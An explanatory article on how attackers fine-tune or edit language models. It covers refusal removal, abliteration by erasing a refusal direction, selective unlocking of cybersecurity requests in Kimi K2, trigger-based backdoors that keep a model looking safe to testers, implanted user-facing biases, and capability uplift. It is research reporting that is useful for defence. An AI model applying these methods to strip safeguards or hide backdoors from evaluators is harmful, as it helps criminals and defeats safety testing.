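# What attackers fine-tune language models to do, beyond removing refusals

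## Refusal removal and the other goals of an attacker

A large language model gets most of its knowledge and skill from pre-training, a long and expensive round of training on books, code and web pages. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, and it costs far less. Companies use it to fit a general model to one job. OpenAI gives the example of Indeed, a hiring platform that sends job seekers personalised recommendations.

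Attackers can also fine-tune models. Their best-known aim is refusal removal, which means making a model comply with harmful requests of every kind. Other attackers want a model that writes code with hidden flaws, has more knowledge of pathogens than its developer gave it, or subtly favours one side of a political dispute. Some of them would gain little from removing refusals alone.

### How a model learns to refuse

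In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate example answers. Training adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, so that each example answer becomes more probable after its prompt. If θ stands for the parameters, training looks for a change Δθ that minimises the sum of −log p(answer | prompt; θ + Δθ) over all the examples. This formula is the same whether the answers are good or harmful. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example answers. The model writes its own, a person or another program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

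Both methods can change all the parameters or train only a small add-on, called an adapter. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each large table of parameters unchanged and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million in all, a correction of rank 8 takes 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The adapter can be published as a small file for anyone with the original model to load on top. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the open sharing of such adapters as commonplace. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on defending published models, lists LoRA among the methods that made it cheaper to strip out safety training.

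Developers train models to refuse with these same tools. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes developers either running SFT on harmful requests with refusals as the answers, or using preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer a refusal over a harmful answer to the same request. By then the model has already gained knowledge from pre-training, some of it dangerous, and learning to refuse does not delete it.

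Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, showed that a model's ability to produce harmful answers is separate from its refusals. They set to zero between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the parameters in one Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models, choosing those that mattered most for harmful answers and least for ordinary work. Harmful answers then dropped sharply, even under jailbreaks (tricks for getting round refusals), but the models could still recognise a harmful request and explain its dangers. Training on a few harmful examples largely brought the harmful answers back, so the models had presumably kept the underlying knowledge.

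An attacker's options also depend on who runs the training. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples and the provider trains a copy of the model on its own machines. The customer can use the result but never receives its weights, and the provider can read the data, test the finished model and withdraw it. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, anyone can download the weights and change them. The developer doesn't see those changes, so any protection has to be built into the weights before release.

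Researchers measure the outcome by giving the model a list of harmful requests. The refusal rate is the share that the model declines, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share that it answers in a harmful way. Suppose a test has 200 requests. A safety-trained model declines 184, gives 10 vague or useless replies and answers 6 harmfully, for a refusal rate of 92% and an ASR of 3%. After an attack, the same model declines 10, gives 40 useless replies and answers 150 harmfully, for a refusal rate of 5% and an ASR of 75%. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because vague or useless replies count toward neither. An attack that damages the model may therefore eliminate refusals while barely raising the ASR.

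Even counting refusals takes some judgement. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) counts them in two ways, by searching each reply for any of 33 stock markers of refusal and by classifying each reply with the WildGuard model.

### From ten examples to one prompt

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, October 2023) is the classic demonstration of refusal removal. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's hosted service, and the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten harmful requests with compliant answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5, counting only the 5s as harmful. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a cost of less than $0.20, and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama 2. With 100 training examples, Llama 2 reached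 80.0%. The training examples did not overlap with the test instructions, so both models had generalised from a few examples to harmful requests more broadly.

OpenAI's screening of uploaded data flagged none of this, and stricter screening would have solved only part of the problem. Fine-tuning on ten other examples, which contained nothing toxic but taught the model a new, wholly obedient persona, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful responses to 87.3%. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of harmless instructions and answers, raised the share from 5.5% to 31.8% without any ill intent.

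Both models are long out of date, but the result has carried over to newer ones, and attackers now need even less data. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) used RL with a single, fairly mild prompt about misinformation and no example answer. A second model scored how directly and specifically each reply complied. The researchers tested versions of the method on 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The ASR of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rose from 13% to 93% on Sorry-Bench, a test with 44 categories of harm, and the model largely kept its scores on tests of general ability.

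Some attackers remove refusals without training, using abliteration, which edits a model's weights to erase the internal direction associated with refusing. According to *Fool's Gold*, refusal in newer models does not lie along one direction and has parts specific to particular kinds of harm, which should make the edit harder. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, from November 2026, compares Qwen3.8, Gemma 4, Olmo 3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2 with their predecessors and concludes that abliteration is "not uniformly" getting harder. In its tests on one pair of small models, repeating the edits with a different random seed changed the refusal rate by a median of 9.4 percentage points and in one case by 25.2, so a modest difference between two generations of a model may be noise.

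Purpose-built protections have a mixed record. Kuo and colleagues used abliteration, rather than fine-tuning, to attack SEAM and TAR, two training methods meant to preserve refusals under hostile fine-tuning. On Llama 3.1 8B with SEAM, the attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 1% to 93%. TAR held up better, with the rate rising only from 29% to 33%, though on another test it rose from 5% to 26%. These figures overstate the success of any single edited version of the model, because a request counted as answered if any of up to 96 versions answered it. Ten well-chosen versions still achieved about 85% of the full effect on average.

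Access to hosted fine-tuning is narrowing. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and to inactive customers in July, and remaining customers cannot start new training from January 6, 2027. Microsoft, however, has extended the period in which existing customers of its cloud service can train GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. These changes do not affect models whose weights are already public.

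### Do all attackers want the same model?

In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) come close to the position that an attacker's other goals hardly matter if refusals are this easy to remove. In their threat model, the part of a security paper that sets out who the attacker is and what the attacker wants, they write that specific harmful objectives vary but "there is instrumental convergence". In AI safety theory, this phrase means that agents with different final goals tend to want the same means. Here the means is a model with no guardrails. Such a model will assist with any crime the attacker has in mind, so nobody needs to train one model for fraud and another for malware.

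Good evidence supports this view. Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3 Haiku, on harmful examples with jailbreaks attached, and the models reached near-maximum harmfulness scores. Three of the four OpenAI models they checked kept their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The work on GPT-4.1 took less than an hour, most of it computing time. Orgad and colleagues found that removing the parameters that mattered for malware also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. If many kinds of harmful answers depend on the same parameters, training a model to give one kind will probably make it give others. Kuo and colleagues observe that hostile fine-tuning often serves to remove refusals rather than to add dangerous skill, because pre-trained models already hold much of the harmful knowledge.

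The argument seems right for the attacker that Murphy and colleagues describe, who wants help with a crime and personally puts the requests to the model. But it assumes that the model already has the necessary knowledge, that the attacker is the one using the model, and that nobody else can inspect it first.

Removing refusals does not add knowledge, so a model that is poor at chemistry will willingly give poor chemistry advice. Murphy and colleagues allow for this when they call a fine-tunable model usable "for any malicious purpose within its capabilities", and they concede that once every attacked model is fully willing, the question becomes how capable it is. Their main measure, StrongREJECT, cannot answer that question because it rates whether an answer is specific and convincing, not whether it is correct. An attacker whose model falls short needs capability uplift, which is a gain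 in what a model can do, or help a person do, rather than in what it is willing to do. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models for such a gain in biology and cyberattack to see how far an attacker could get. Most attackers would spend less by waiting for a stronger open-weight model and removing its refusals.

The argument also fails when the victim is the model's user. Suppose an attacker publishes a model in the hope that programmers will install its insecure code or that voters will absorb its slant. Those people ask harmless questions, so removing refusals gains the attacker nothing. This attacker wants to implant a habit, bias or deception that the users did not ask for. The implanted behaviour can even be over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests, which Li and colleagues count among the things attackers try to induce. They describe an attack on small models, of up to 3 billion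 parameters, that lies dormant until the victim fine-tunes the model for some ordinary purpose. Depending on the version of the attack, the model then inserts advertisements, refuses too much, or complies with harmful requests.

Some attackers need the model to look safe. A model without refusals fails the simplest safety test, which is to send it harmful requests and read the replies. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor by training it to answer harmfully only when a request contained a secret trigger. It gave harmful answers to 4.2% of requests without the trigger, close to the original model's 1.8%, and to 63.3% of requests with it. Training on the same number of harmful examples without any trigger had produced a higher rate, 91.8%. Adding a trigger does not always weaken the attack, though. On GPT-4o, Murphy and colleagues found that one kind of trigger roughly doubled the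 harmfulness score.

### Three questions to ask of an attack

An attack can change a model's willingness, ability or disposition. Willingness is what the model agrees to do, and ability is what it can do. Disposition is how it behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful, including what it recommends, what it leaves out and how sure it sounds. Refusal removal changes willingness. A safety test that counts refusals measures willingness, so it can miss changes in ability or disposition.

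Refusal removal is meant to work on all kinds of harmful request, but an attacker may want only one kind answered, which is called selective unlocking. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) describes a version of the open-weight model Kimi K2 whose refusals were removed only for cybersecurity. Refusal removal may also change more than its users realise. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) reports that abliterated versions of a Gemma 4 and a Qwen3 model bet on a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 and 7.4 percentage points, and used fewer words of uncertainty when criticising their own decisions. Fafuła registered the prediction about optimism in advance, but the finding on uncertainty was exploratory. All the edited models came from a single author. They were made by editing weights, so the results apply to fine-tuning only by analogy. Fine-tuning has its own, more alarming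 unintended effect, emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task leads to broad harmful behaviour.

Refusal removal usually harms somebody outside the conversation, such as the target of malware, while the user gets what they asked for and has no reason to report it. An implanted behaviour harms the user, who would complain if they noticed it, so concealment matters far more.

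Li and colleagues sort attackers' objectives differently. They list five, and note that individual studies do not pursue all of them at once.

| Objective in Li and colleagues | What it means | Nearest question |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional effectiveness | The model misbehaves when a trigger appears | Width |
| Stealthiness | Normal requests still get normal performance | None |
| Persistence | The behaviour survives further fine-tuning or attempts at repair | None |
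| Safety boundary subversion | The model refuses less, or refuses too much | Willingness |
| Transferability | The behaviour spreads across languages, tasks or model families | Width |

Most entries describe how well an attack works, which makes sense in a survey that compares methods of attack and defence. Only safety boundary subversion describes what the attacker gains. The list omits capability uplift and who the victim is, although much of the survey concerns people who download a tampered model in good faith. It does include persistence, which the three questions leave out. Persistence can decide whether an attack on users matters at all, because a hidden bias that disappears the first time a user fine-tunes the model will not do much harm.

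One attack in the survey fits neither scheme well. The attacker tampers with a model before release, a victim fine-tunes it on private records, and the attacker can then query the result to work out whether a particular record was in the data. The people harmed are those whose records the victim used, and they may never have used the model themselves. The tampering changes how strong a trace the model's training leaves of each record, which is not quite a change in willingness, ability or disposition.

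## Unlocking one kind of harmful request

Selective unlocking is harder to spot than general refusal removal, because a tester who asks about other subjects still gets refusals. It also has legitimate uses. A company that breaks into its clients' networks with their permission wants a model that will help with an attack, but doesn't need it to write threats.

The best-documented case came from such a customer. In July 2026, three researchers at Cracken AI, which uses language models for authorised hacking, published *Not All Refusals Are Equal*. They tried to remove only the refusals of cybersecurity requests from 24 open-weight models, which ranged from 0.6 billion to about a trillion parameters. Their main example is the largest, Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

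### Erasing a direction

The researchers used abliteration, so they edited the weights directly and did no fine-tuning.

As a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, which can be treated as a point in space. The average point for requests the model refuses differs from the average point for requests it answers, and the line between the two gives a direction r, scaled to length 1. The product h·r measures how far an activation h extends along r, and h − (h·r)r is the same activation without that component. For example, with only two numbers per activation, if r is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (5, 10), then h·r is 11, and removing that component leaves (−1.6, 1.2), whose product with r is zero. Abliteration builds this subtraction into the weights, so the edited layers no longer add anything along r. This removes the signal that used to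 lead to a refusal and preserves most of the model's other behaviour.

What the edit unlocks depends on what r represents. If a model has a single direction for all refusals, erasing it unlocks every kind of harmful request. If the direction for refusing hacking requests is partly separate, an editor could erase the separate part and leave other refusals in place. The Cracken AI researchers' first attempts reduced refusals of every kind, and they got a selective result only after changing how they isolated the direction.

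### Kimi K2 before and after

The researchers tested the edited Kimi K2 on two sets of requests. They wrote one themselves, with 306 prompts in six categories, more than half of them about cybersecurity. The other combined 360 harmful prompts from three public benchmarks.

| Test set | Kind of request | Refused before | Refused after | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own | Cybersecurity | 100% | 7% | 93 |
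| | Privacy violation | 100% | 44% | 56 |
| | Illegal goods | 100% | 56% | 44 |
| | Violence | 100% | 75% | 25 |
| | Misinformation | 100% | 88% | 12 |
| | Explicit content | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Public benchmarks | Cybercrime | 88% | 51% | 37 |
| | Misinformation | 98% | 74% | 24 |
| | Harassment and bullying | 88% | 74% | 14 |
| | Chemical and biological | 100% | 88% | 12 |
| | Copyright | 50% | 40% | 10 |
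| | Illegal activities | 91% | 85% | 6 |

On the researchers' own requests, the model refused almost no cybersecurity requests and stopped refusing more than half of the privacy requests, but it still refused every request for explicit content. Refusals fell by an average of 27.4 points across the five untargeted categories, and cybersecurity refusals fell about 3.4 times as far. On the public benchmarks, cybercrime refusals fell by 37 points, 2.8 times the average drop of 13.2 points in the other categories.

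The paper claims a 13-fold selectivity but does not show the calculation. The figure may come from dividing the 93-point drop by the 7% of refusals that survived, which gives 13.3, but neither number involves any other category. Compared with privacy, the category that lost the most refusals after cybersecurity, the ratio is 93 to 56, or 1.7. The edit was still far more selective than the usual kind. According to the paper, publicly shared "uncensored" versions of Kimi K2 refuse between 0% and 20% of requests in every category.

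Small samples make the side effects hard to measure precisely. The researchers' own set had 32 prompts each for privacy, violence, misinformation and illegal goods, and 16 for explicit content, and the set included some harmless prompts. Even if all 32 privacy prompts were harmful, a 44% refusal rate would mean 14 refusals, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate would be roughly 28% to 61%.

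The public benchmarks are probably the better guide to how the model would respond to a stranger's questions, because the researchers found that edited models complied less readily the more a request differed from those used to make the edit. The edited Kimi K2 still refused half of the public cybercrime requests, so the edit unlocked the kind of hacking question its editors had in mind but only part of cybercrime as a whole.

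The refusal counts are rough as well. The researchers searched each reply for 31 phrase patterns, such as "I cannot", and counted any match as a refusal. This misses polite evasions that use none of the phrases, and it counts replies that open with an apology and then answer the question. Such replies can be common. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small coding model fine-tuned on harmful examples answered 83 of 110 harmful requests with a reply that began as a refusal and then turned harmful. The error in Kimi K2's figures could therefore run in either direction. The researchers also did not check whether Kimi K2's hacking advice was any good. They did check general knowledge with the MMLU test, and the largest fall in any of the 24 models was 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1.

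### The other 23 models

The researchers applied a uniform version of the edit to all 24 models and tested them on the public benchmarks. On average, refusals of misinformation requests fell the most, by 22.3 points, although the edit had targeted hacking. Cybercrime refusals fell by 15.5 points and copyright refusals by 8.2. Kimi K2 was the only model whose cybercrime refusals clearly fell more than its refusals in every other category, though the paper also describes Gemma 3 12B as unusually selective. Phi-4-mini and Gemma 3 27B lost refusals in every category, while Mistral Large did not change. The researchers note that other tools can remove Mistral Large's refusals, but only all of them together.

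Model size explains little of this. Qwen3 8B's refusal rate fell by up to 38.9 points, while the larger Qwen3 14B's fell by 1.4. According to the paper, the strongest predictor is the safety training method. Refusal rates fell by a median of about 30 points in models trained with direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training, and by 5 to 8 points in models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The GRPO figure doesn't fit the paper's own data, which list Qwen3 8B as a GRPO model. All the GRPO models also come from one developer, Alibaba, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from the effects of everything else Alibaba does differently.

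*On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) isolated refusal directions in a similar way on the small model Qwen 3.5 2B. At best, the edited model answered 1 of 10 requests it had previously refused, while a standard, unselective edit unlocked all 10. Petrov wanted a cleaner way to remove every refusal, not a selective one, and tested only one model, which has an unusual architecture. The result still suggests a trade-off, because subtracting what harmful and harmless requests on the same subject had in common left too little to change the model's behaviour when removed.

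Selective unlocking also works on models much smaller than Kimi K2. *REPIT* (Siu, Henry and colleagues, 2025) altered the activations of five open models with roughly 4 to 24 billion parameters. Attack success reached 40% to 70% on questions about weapons of mass destruction but stayed near 10% on other harmful requests.

### Training on one kind of harm

Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service cannot edit the weights, so an attacker using one has to get the same result by choosing training examples. Few published experiments train a model on one kind of harm and then report refusals for each of the others. The fullest is in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at ACL, the main computational linguistics conference, in July 2026.

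They worked with two open-weight models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B v0.3. In separate runs they targeted cybersecurity and "safety", a broad category that they assembled from general safety benchmarks. They then measured refusals in seven categories. One of their methods was ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers, and it had these effects on Qwen's refusal rates:

| Kind of request | Original model | After training on cybersecurity | After training on safety |
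|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 93% | 13% | 5% |
| Safety | 98% | 83% | 13.2% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Bias | 100% | 94% | 34.5% |
| Sensitive content | 35% | 33.3% | 17.5% |
| Medical and legal | 41.7% | 41.7% | 21.9% |
| Privacy | 32% | 31.5% | 12% |

Training on cybersecurity mainly reduced refusals in that category, which fell by 80 points. Refusals in the other six categories fell by an average of 3.9 points, a cleaner separation than Kimi K2's. The experiment's design favored this result in two ways. The original model refused fewer than half of the requests in three of those six categories, so refusals there had less room to fall. The cybersecurity test requests also came from the same benchmark as the training requests, and the experiment did not test the model on other hacking questions. Mistral behaved similarly, with cybersecurity refusals falling from 67% to 7.5%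 and safety refusals from 94% to 75%.

Training on safety unlocked nearly everything, lowering refusals outside the target category by an average of 41.5 points. Cybersecurity refusals fell further than the safety refusals that the training targeted, and ended lower than after training on cybersecurity. This last comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers retrained all of Qwen's parameters for safety but only an adapter for cybersecurity. Both Mistral runs used adapters, and training on safety left cybersecurity refusals at 17%, compared with 7.5% after training on cybersecurity.

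The researchers' own method, refusal unlearning, needs no harmful answers. They collected the model's refusals in one category and trained it to make them less probable. The results resembled those of fine-tuning. On Qwen, unlearning cybersecurity refusals cut them to 10% and left safety refusals at 91%, but on Mistral the same procedure reduced safety refusals from 94% to 64%. The method requires control over the training objective, so it suits an attacker with an open-weight model better than a customer who can only upload examples.

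Mushtaq and colleagues call this spread emergent misalignment, though the term usually describes broad harmful behaviour, which is much more serious than a lost refusal. They contained much of the spread by also training the model to refuse requests in the other categories. In the safety run on Qwen, the model fine-tuned with this added training refused 75% of cybersecurity requests instead of 5%, and 85% of bias requests instead of 34.5%, while safety refusals stayed low, at 16%. Its score on MMLU, a test of general ability, fell from 71.7 to 63, but most of that fall also occurred without the added training. The researchers propose the technique for developers with good reasons to make a narrow change, such as building a medical chatbot. It would work equally well for an attacker who wants a model that still looks safe.

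Fine-tuning on examples from outside a category can also unlock that category. In November 2026, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on three sets of 300 harmful examples. Two sets concerned code and cyberattack, and the third contained general harmful requests. All three weakened the model's refusals of harmful coding requests, but the general set weakened them most, with attack success rates of 98.5%, 91.6% and 97.2% on three tests of harmful coding. The sets may differ in more than subject, for instance in how fully the example answers comply. The scoring was also generous, since it counted replies that engaged with a request without being clearly severe. The researchers tested only coding requests at this step, so the experiment doesn't show whether the code-specific sets also unlocked fraud or violence.

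This result means that companies selling fine-tuning can't reliably predict which requests a trained model will comply with from the subject of the customer's data. Tian and colleagues built a defence, SAFEHOLD, that ignores the subject. The provider picks eight harmful requests in advance. At every training step, the provider penalises the model if its first response to these requests drifts from the original model's, or if it fails to carry a refusal through to the end. Across five models and the three coding tests, SAFEHOLD cut the average attack success rate from 95.1% to 23.1%. Models trained with it also wrote better ordinary code than models fine-tuned without it. The defence works only where the provider runs the training.

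The single-prompt attack by Russinovich and colleagues unlocked many kinds of harmful text, but its effect spread much less when they adapted it to an image model. They trained a safety-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 only on sexual requests. Harmful output on such requests rose from 56% to nearly 90%, while the rise for violent and disturbing images was smaller and less consistent. They suggest that a text model only has to stop refusing, whereas the image model may never have learned some of the harmful concepts. If so, the limited spread came from a lack of ability, and we can infer little from it about how refusals are organised.

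### Do different harms share one mechanism?

Selective unlocking should work only to the extent that a model handles different harms separately. Researchers disagree about how much models do this, partly because they study different things, such as how a model recognises a harmful request, how it decides to refuse, and whether it can write the harmful answer. These may depend on different parts of the network.

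The strongest evidence for a shared mechanism is about how a model writes harmful answers, not how it decides whether to refuse. Orgad and colleagues found that removing the parameters behind malware also reduced other harmful output. The malware parameters they identified overlapped substantially with those for physical harm, while the overlap with those for trivia questions was close to zero. But a model could use the same parameters to write every kind of harmful answer and still have a separate refusal mechanism for each kind, in which case it would still be possible to unlock only one.

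Evidence is mixed on whether models refuse different kinds of request through separate mechanisms. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed refusal directions for 11 kinds of request, including hate speech, help with crime and questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the typical cosine similarity between two directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. But pushing the model's activations along any one of them made it refuse more of everything, including harmless requests. The refusal rate was much the same for each direction, and the choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. Erasing the direction for safety refusals also made refusals collapse on other safety tests, but the model still declined 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

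These results weaken one explanation for the Kimi K2 case. The Cracken AI researchers measured refusal directions in five of their models, not including Kimi K2, and found that cybersecurity had the most distinct one. Its similarity to the other categories was 0.56 to 0.70, compared with 0.94 between illegal goods and violence. But Joad and colleagues found that distinct directions can control the same refusals. The measured directions may also differ because of subject matter rather than refusal, since the researchers appear to have compared harmful requests in every category with the same pool of harmless ones.

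Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found that two kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B can be suppressed separately. Suppressing the internal features linked to refusing harmful content cut those refusals from 100% to 55%, while the model still refused every request to reveal its own instructions. Suppressing the features linked to refusing to reveal instructions cut those refusals to 35% and left refusals of harmful content at 95%. They used only 10 to 20 test requests per category. A request to reveal the model's instructions is also very different from a request to build a weapon, so the finding does not show whether refusals of two kinds of harm, such as hacking and privacy violation, would separate as clearly.

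Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, tested that more directly. In three models, they computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of harm and subtracted the part that all the kinds had in common. They then added the remainder to the models' activations during harmless requests. For hate and violence, and for adult content, this often made the models judge a harmless request to be harmful. For malware and fraud, it had little or no effect. In Qwen2.5 7B, the remainder for hate and violence raised judgements of harm by 60.6 points but caused refusals in only 1% of cases.

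On this evidence, malware should be a poor candidate for selective unlocking, because little of its harm signal is specific to malware, but the result from Kimi K2 suggests otherwise. The two findings may be compatible. Park and colleagues tested whether a signal can trigger a refusal in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, while the Cracken AI researchers edited Kimi K2, a model more than a hundred times as large, to test whether refusals depend on a signal. A large shared component and a smaller specific one would also explain why refusals of privacy requests fell along with refusals of hacking requests. The Cracken AI researchers targeted only cybersecurity, so their work doesn't show whether explicit content, which Kimi K2 kept refusing throughout, could have been unlocked as easily.

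## Training a model to be more capable in biology and cyberattack

Removing a model's refusals does not make it more skilled. OpenAI ran the fullest public test of how much skill fine-tuning can add, using gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the open-weight gpt-oss models it released on August 5, 2025. CFG, a European think tank, notes that the company had delayed the release in July for extra safety testing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they tried to make the model as dangerous as they could before its release.

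### An attacker with a seven-figure budget

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, has the software to run RL on a large model, can gather specialist data and can spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on computing. They assumed this attacker could continue training gpt-oss but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch. The budget alone would barely rule out building one. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model's training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or $8.4 million at $4 an hour. The assumption that the attacker couldn't build one therefore depends at least as much on expertise, data and the cost of failed attempts.

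The researchers treated removing refusals and raising skill as separate goals. To remove refusals, they used RL that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model could still match its earlier scores on tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. To raise skill, they ran RL on tasks from one field at a time. The biology model practised searching and reading with a web browser as it reasoned, and it also learned to comply with unsafe requests. The cybersecurity model practised hacking puzzles in a command-line terminal with standard security tools.

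The researchers then tested the released model, a version trained only to comply, and the versions trained for skill. If the version trained only to comply scores higher than the released model, the gain comes from willingness to answer. Any further gain in a version trained for skill comes from greater ability or better use of tools.

### What the biology training added

OpenAI compared the results with those of its closed model o3 and three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). It also had scores from human experts, mostly biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience.

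| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | about 20% | Higher | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how (multiple choice) | 80% | Lower | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Lower | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
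| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |

The expert scores are not all comparable. The 80% on laboratory know-how is a group score, based on the answer that most experts chose. An individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and every model beat that. The 36.4% is also an 80th-percentile score, from 12 experts.

The fine-tuned model was strong on written questions but weaker at working out why an experiment had failed. The researchers noticed this gap early on and added training to close it, but the model still fell short of the experts.

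The one-point lead over o3 means little, because o3 scores higher on the same test in the model card. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives o3's margin as 1.2 points. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the model card covers the released one.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out.

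Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and to the browsing tool. Little of it seems to have come from new knowledge of biology. An attacker who only removed the refusals and connected the model to a search engine would probably have got much of the benefit for far less than a seven-figure sum.

### A score of zero

The released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on the test of long written answers because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the human experts. The 0.0 was far too low as a measure of the model's knowledge.

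A score like this is the share of questions that the model answers multiplied by the share of those answers that are right. Suppose one model answers 10% of the questions and gets half of those right, while another answers all of them and gets 5% right. Both score 5%. Removing the refusals would raise the first model's score to around 50%, assuming that the questions it refused were no harder than the ones it answered, but the second model's score would stay at 5%.

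Most of OpenAI's other biology tests avoid this problem by asking harmless questions about ordinary laboratory work, which gpt-oss answered. These tests measure ability more cleanly but are somewhat less realistic, because harmless questions only stand in for dangerous ones.

The rival models also refused questions on the long-answer test, and OpenAI used jailbreaks to get their answers. That creates another difficulty, because a jailbreak can make the answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the damage. Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon are correct, so they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems, and then unlocked the models with eight kinds of attack. They define the jailbreak tax as

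tax = (B − J) / B

where B is the share of questions that the original model gets right, and J is the share of the unlocked model's answers that are right, leaving out refusals. If B is 80% and J is 60%, the tax is 25%.

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. One attack, in which another model keeps rewriting the request until it gets through, removed up to 91% of that accuracy, which would leave about 8% of its answers correct. Fine-tuning the refusals away largely preserved accuracy. Attacks with similar success rates reduced accuracy by very different amounts, and larger models did not lose less. Nikolić and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, with its own safety training, on mathematics problems reworded to appear to be about crime. Two attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

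These results suggest that an attacker who wants correct answers should prefer fine-tuning to prompt tricks that distort the question. But Nikolić and colleagues undid the refusals by training on legitimate questions and answers, which is mostly a favourable case for accuracy. Training on careless harmful answers may make the model careless too. The results also suggest that OpenAI may have underestimated rival open-weight models on the long-answer test, because it jailbroke them but fine-tuned gpt-oss.

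### Why the hacking model barely improved

For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver exploits a flaw in a prepared system to find hidden text. It kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher on these than the original, within the margin of error, and 3 points below o3. OpenAI also built five simulated networks in which an attacker has to chain several steps. Every model, including o3, scored 0% on these without hints.

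Removing refusals couldn't help, because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Browsing helped little, since even after training the model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches, which have little to do with security. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general tasks of this kind, so it had little left to learn from a few hundred puzzles. The researchers also tried SFT on a stronger model's successful solutions and several ways of choosing among multiple attempts, but none of these added more than four points.

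An attacker can also simply try again. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, and it estimated the effect of further attempts with the formula

share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success in a single attempt and α allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. If attempts are independent, α is 1, and a 10% chance per attempt becomes 72% after 12 attempts. If α is 0.5, it becomes only 31%. Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws could afford that many attempts. Someone breaking into a live system would probably set off alarms long before then.

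### Was the added risk small?

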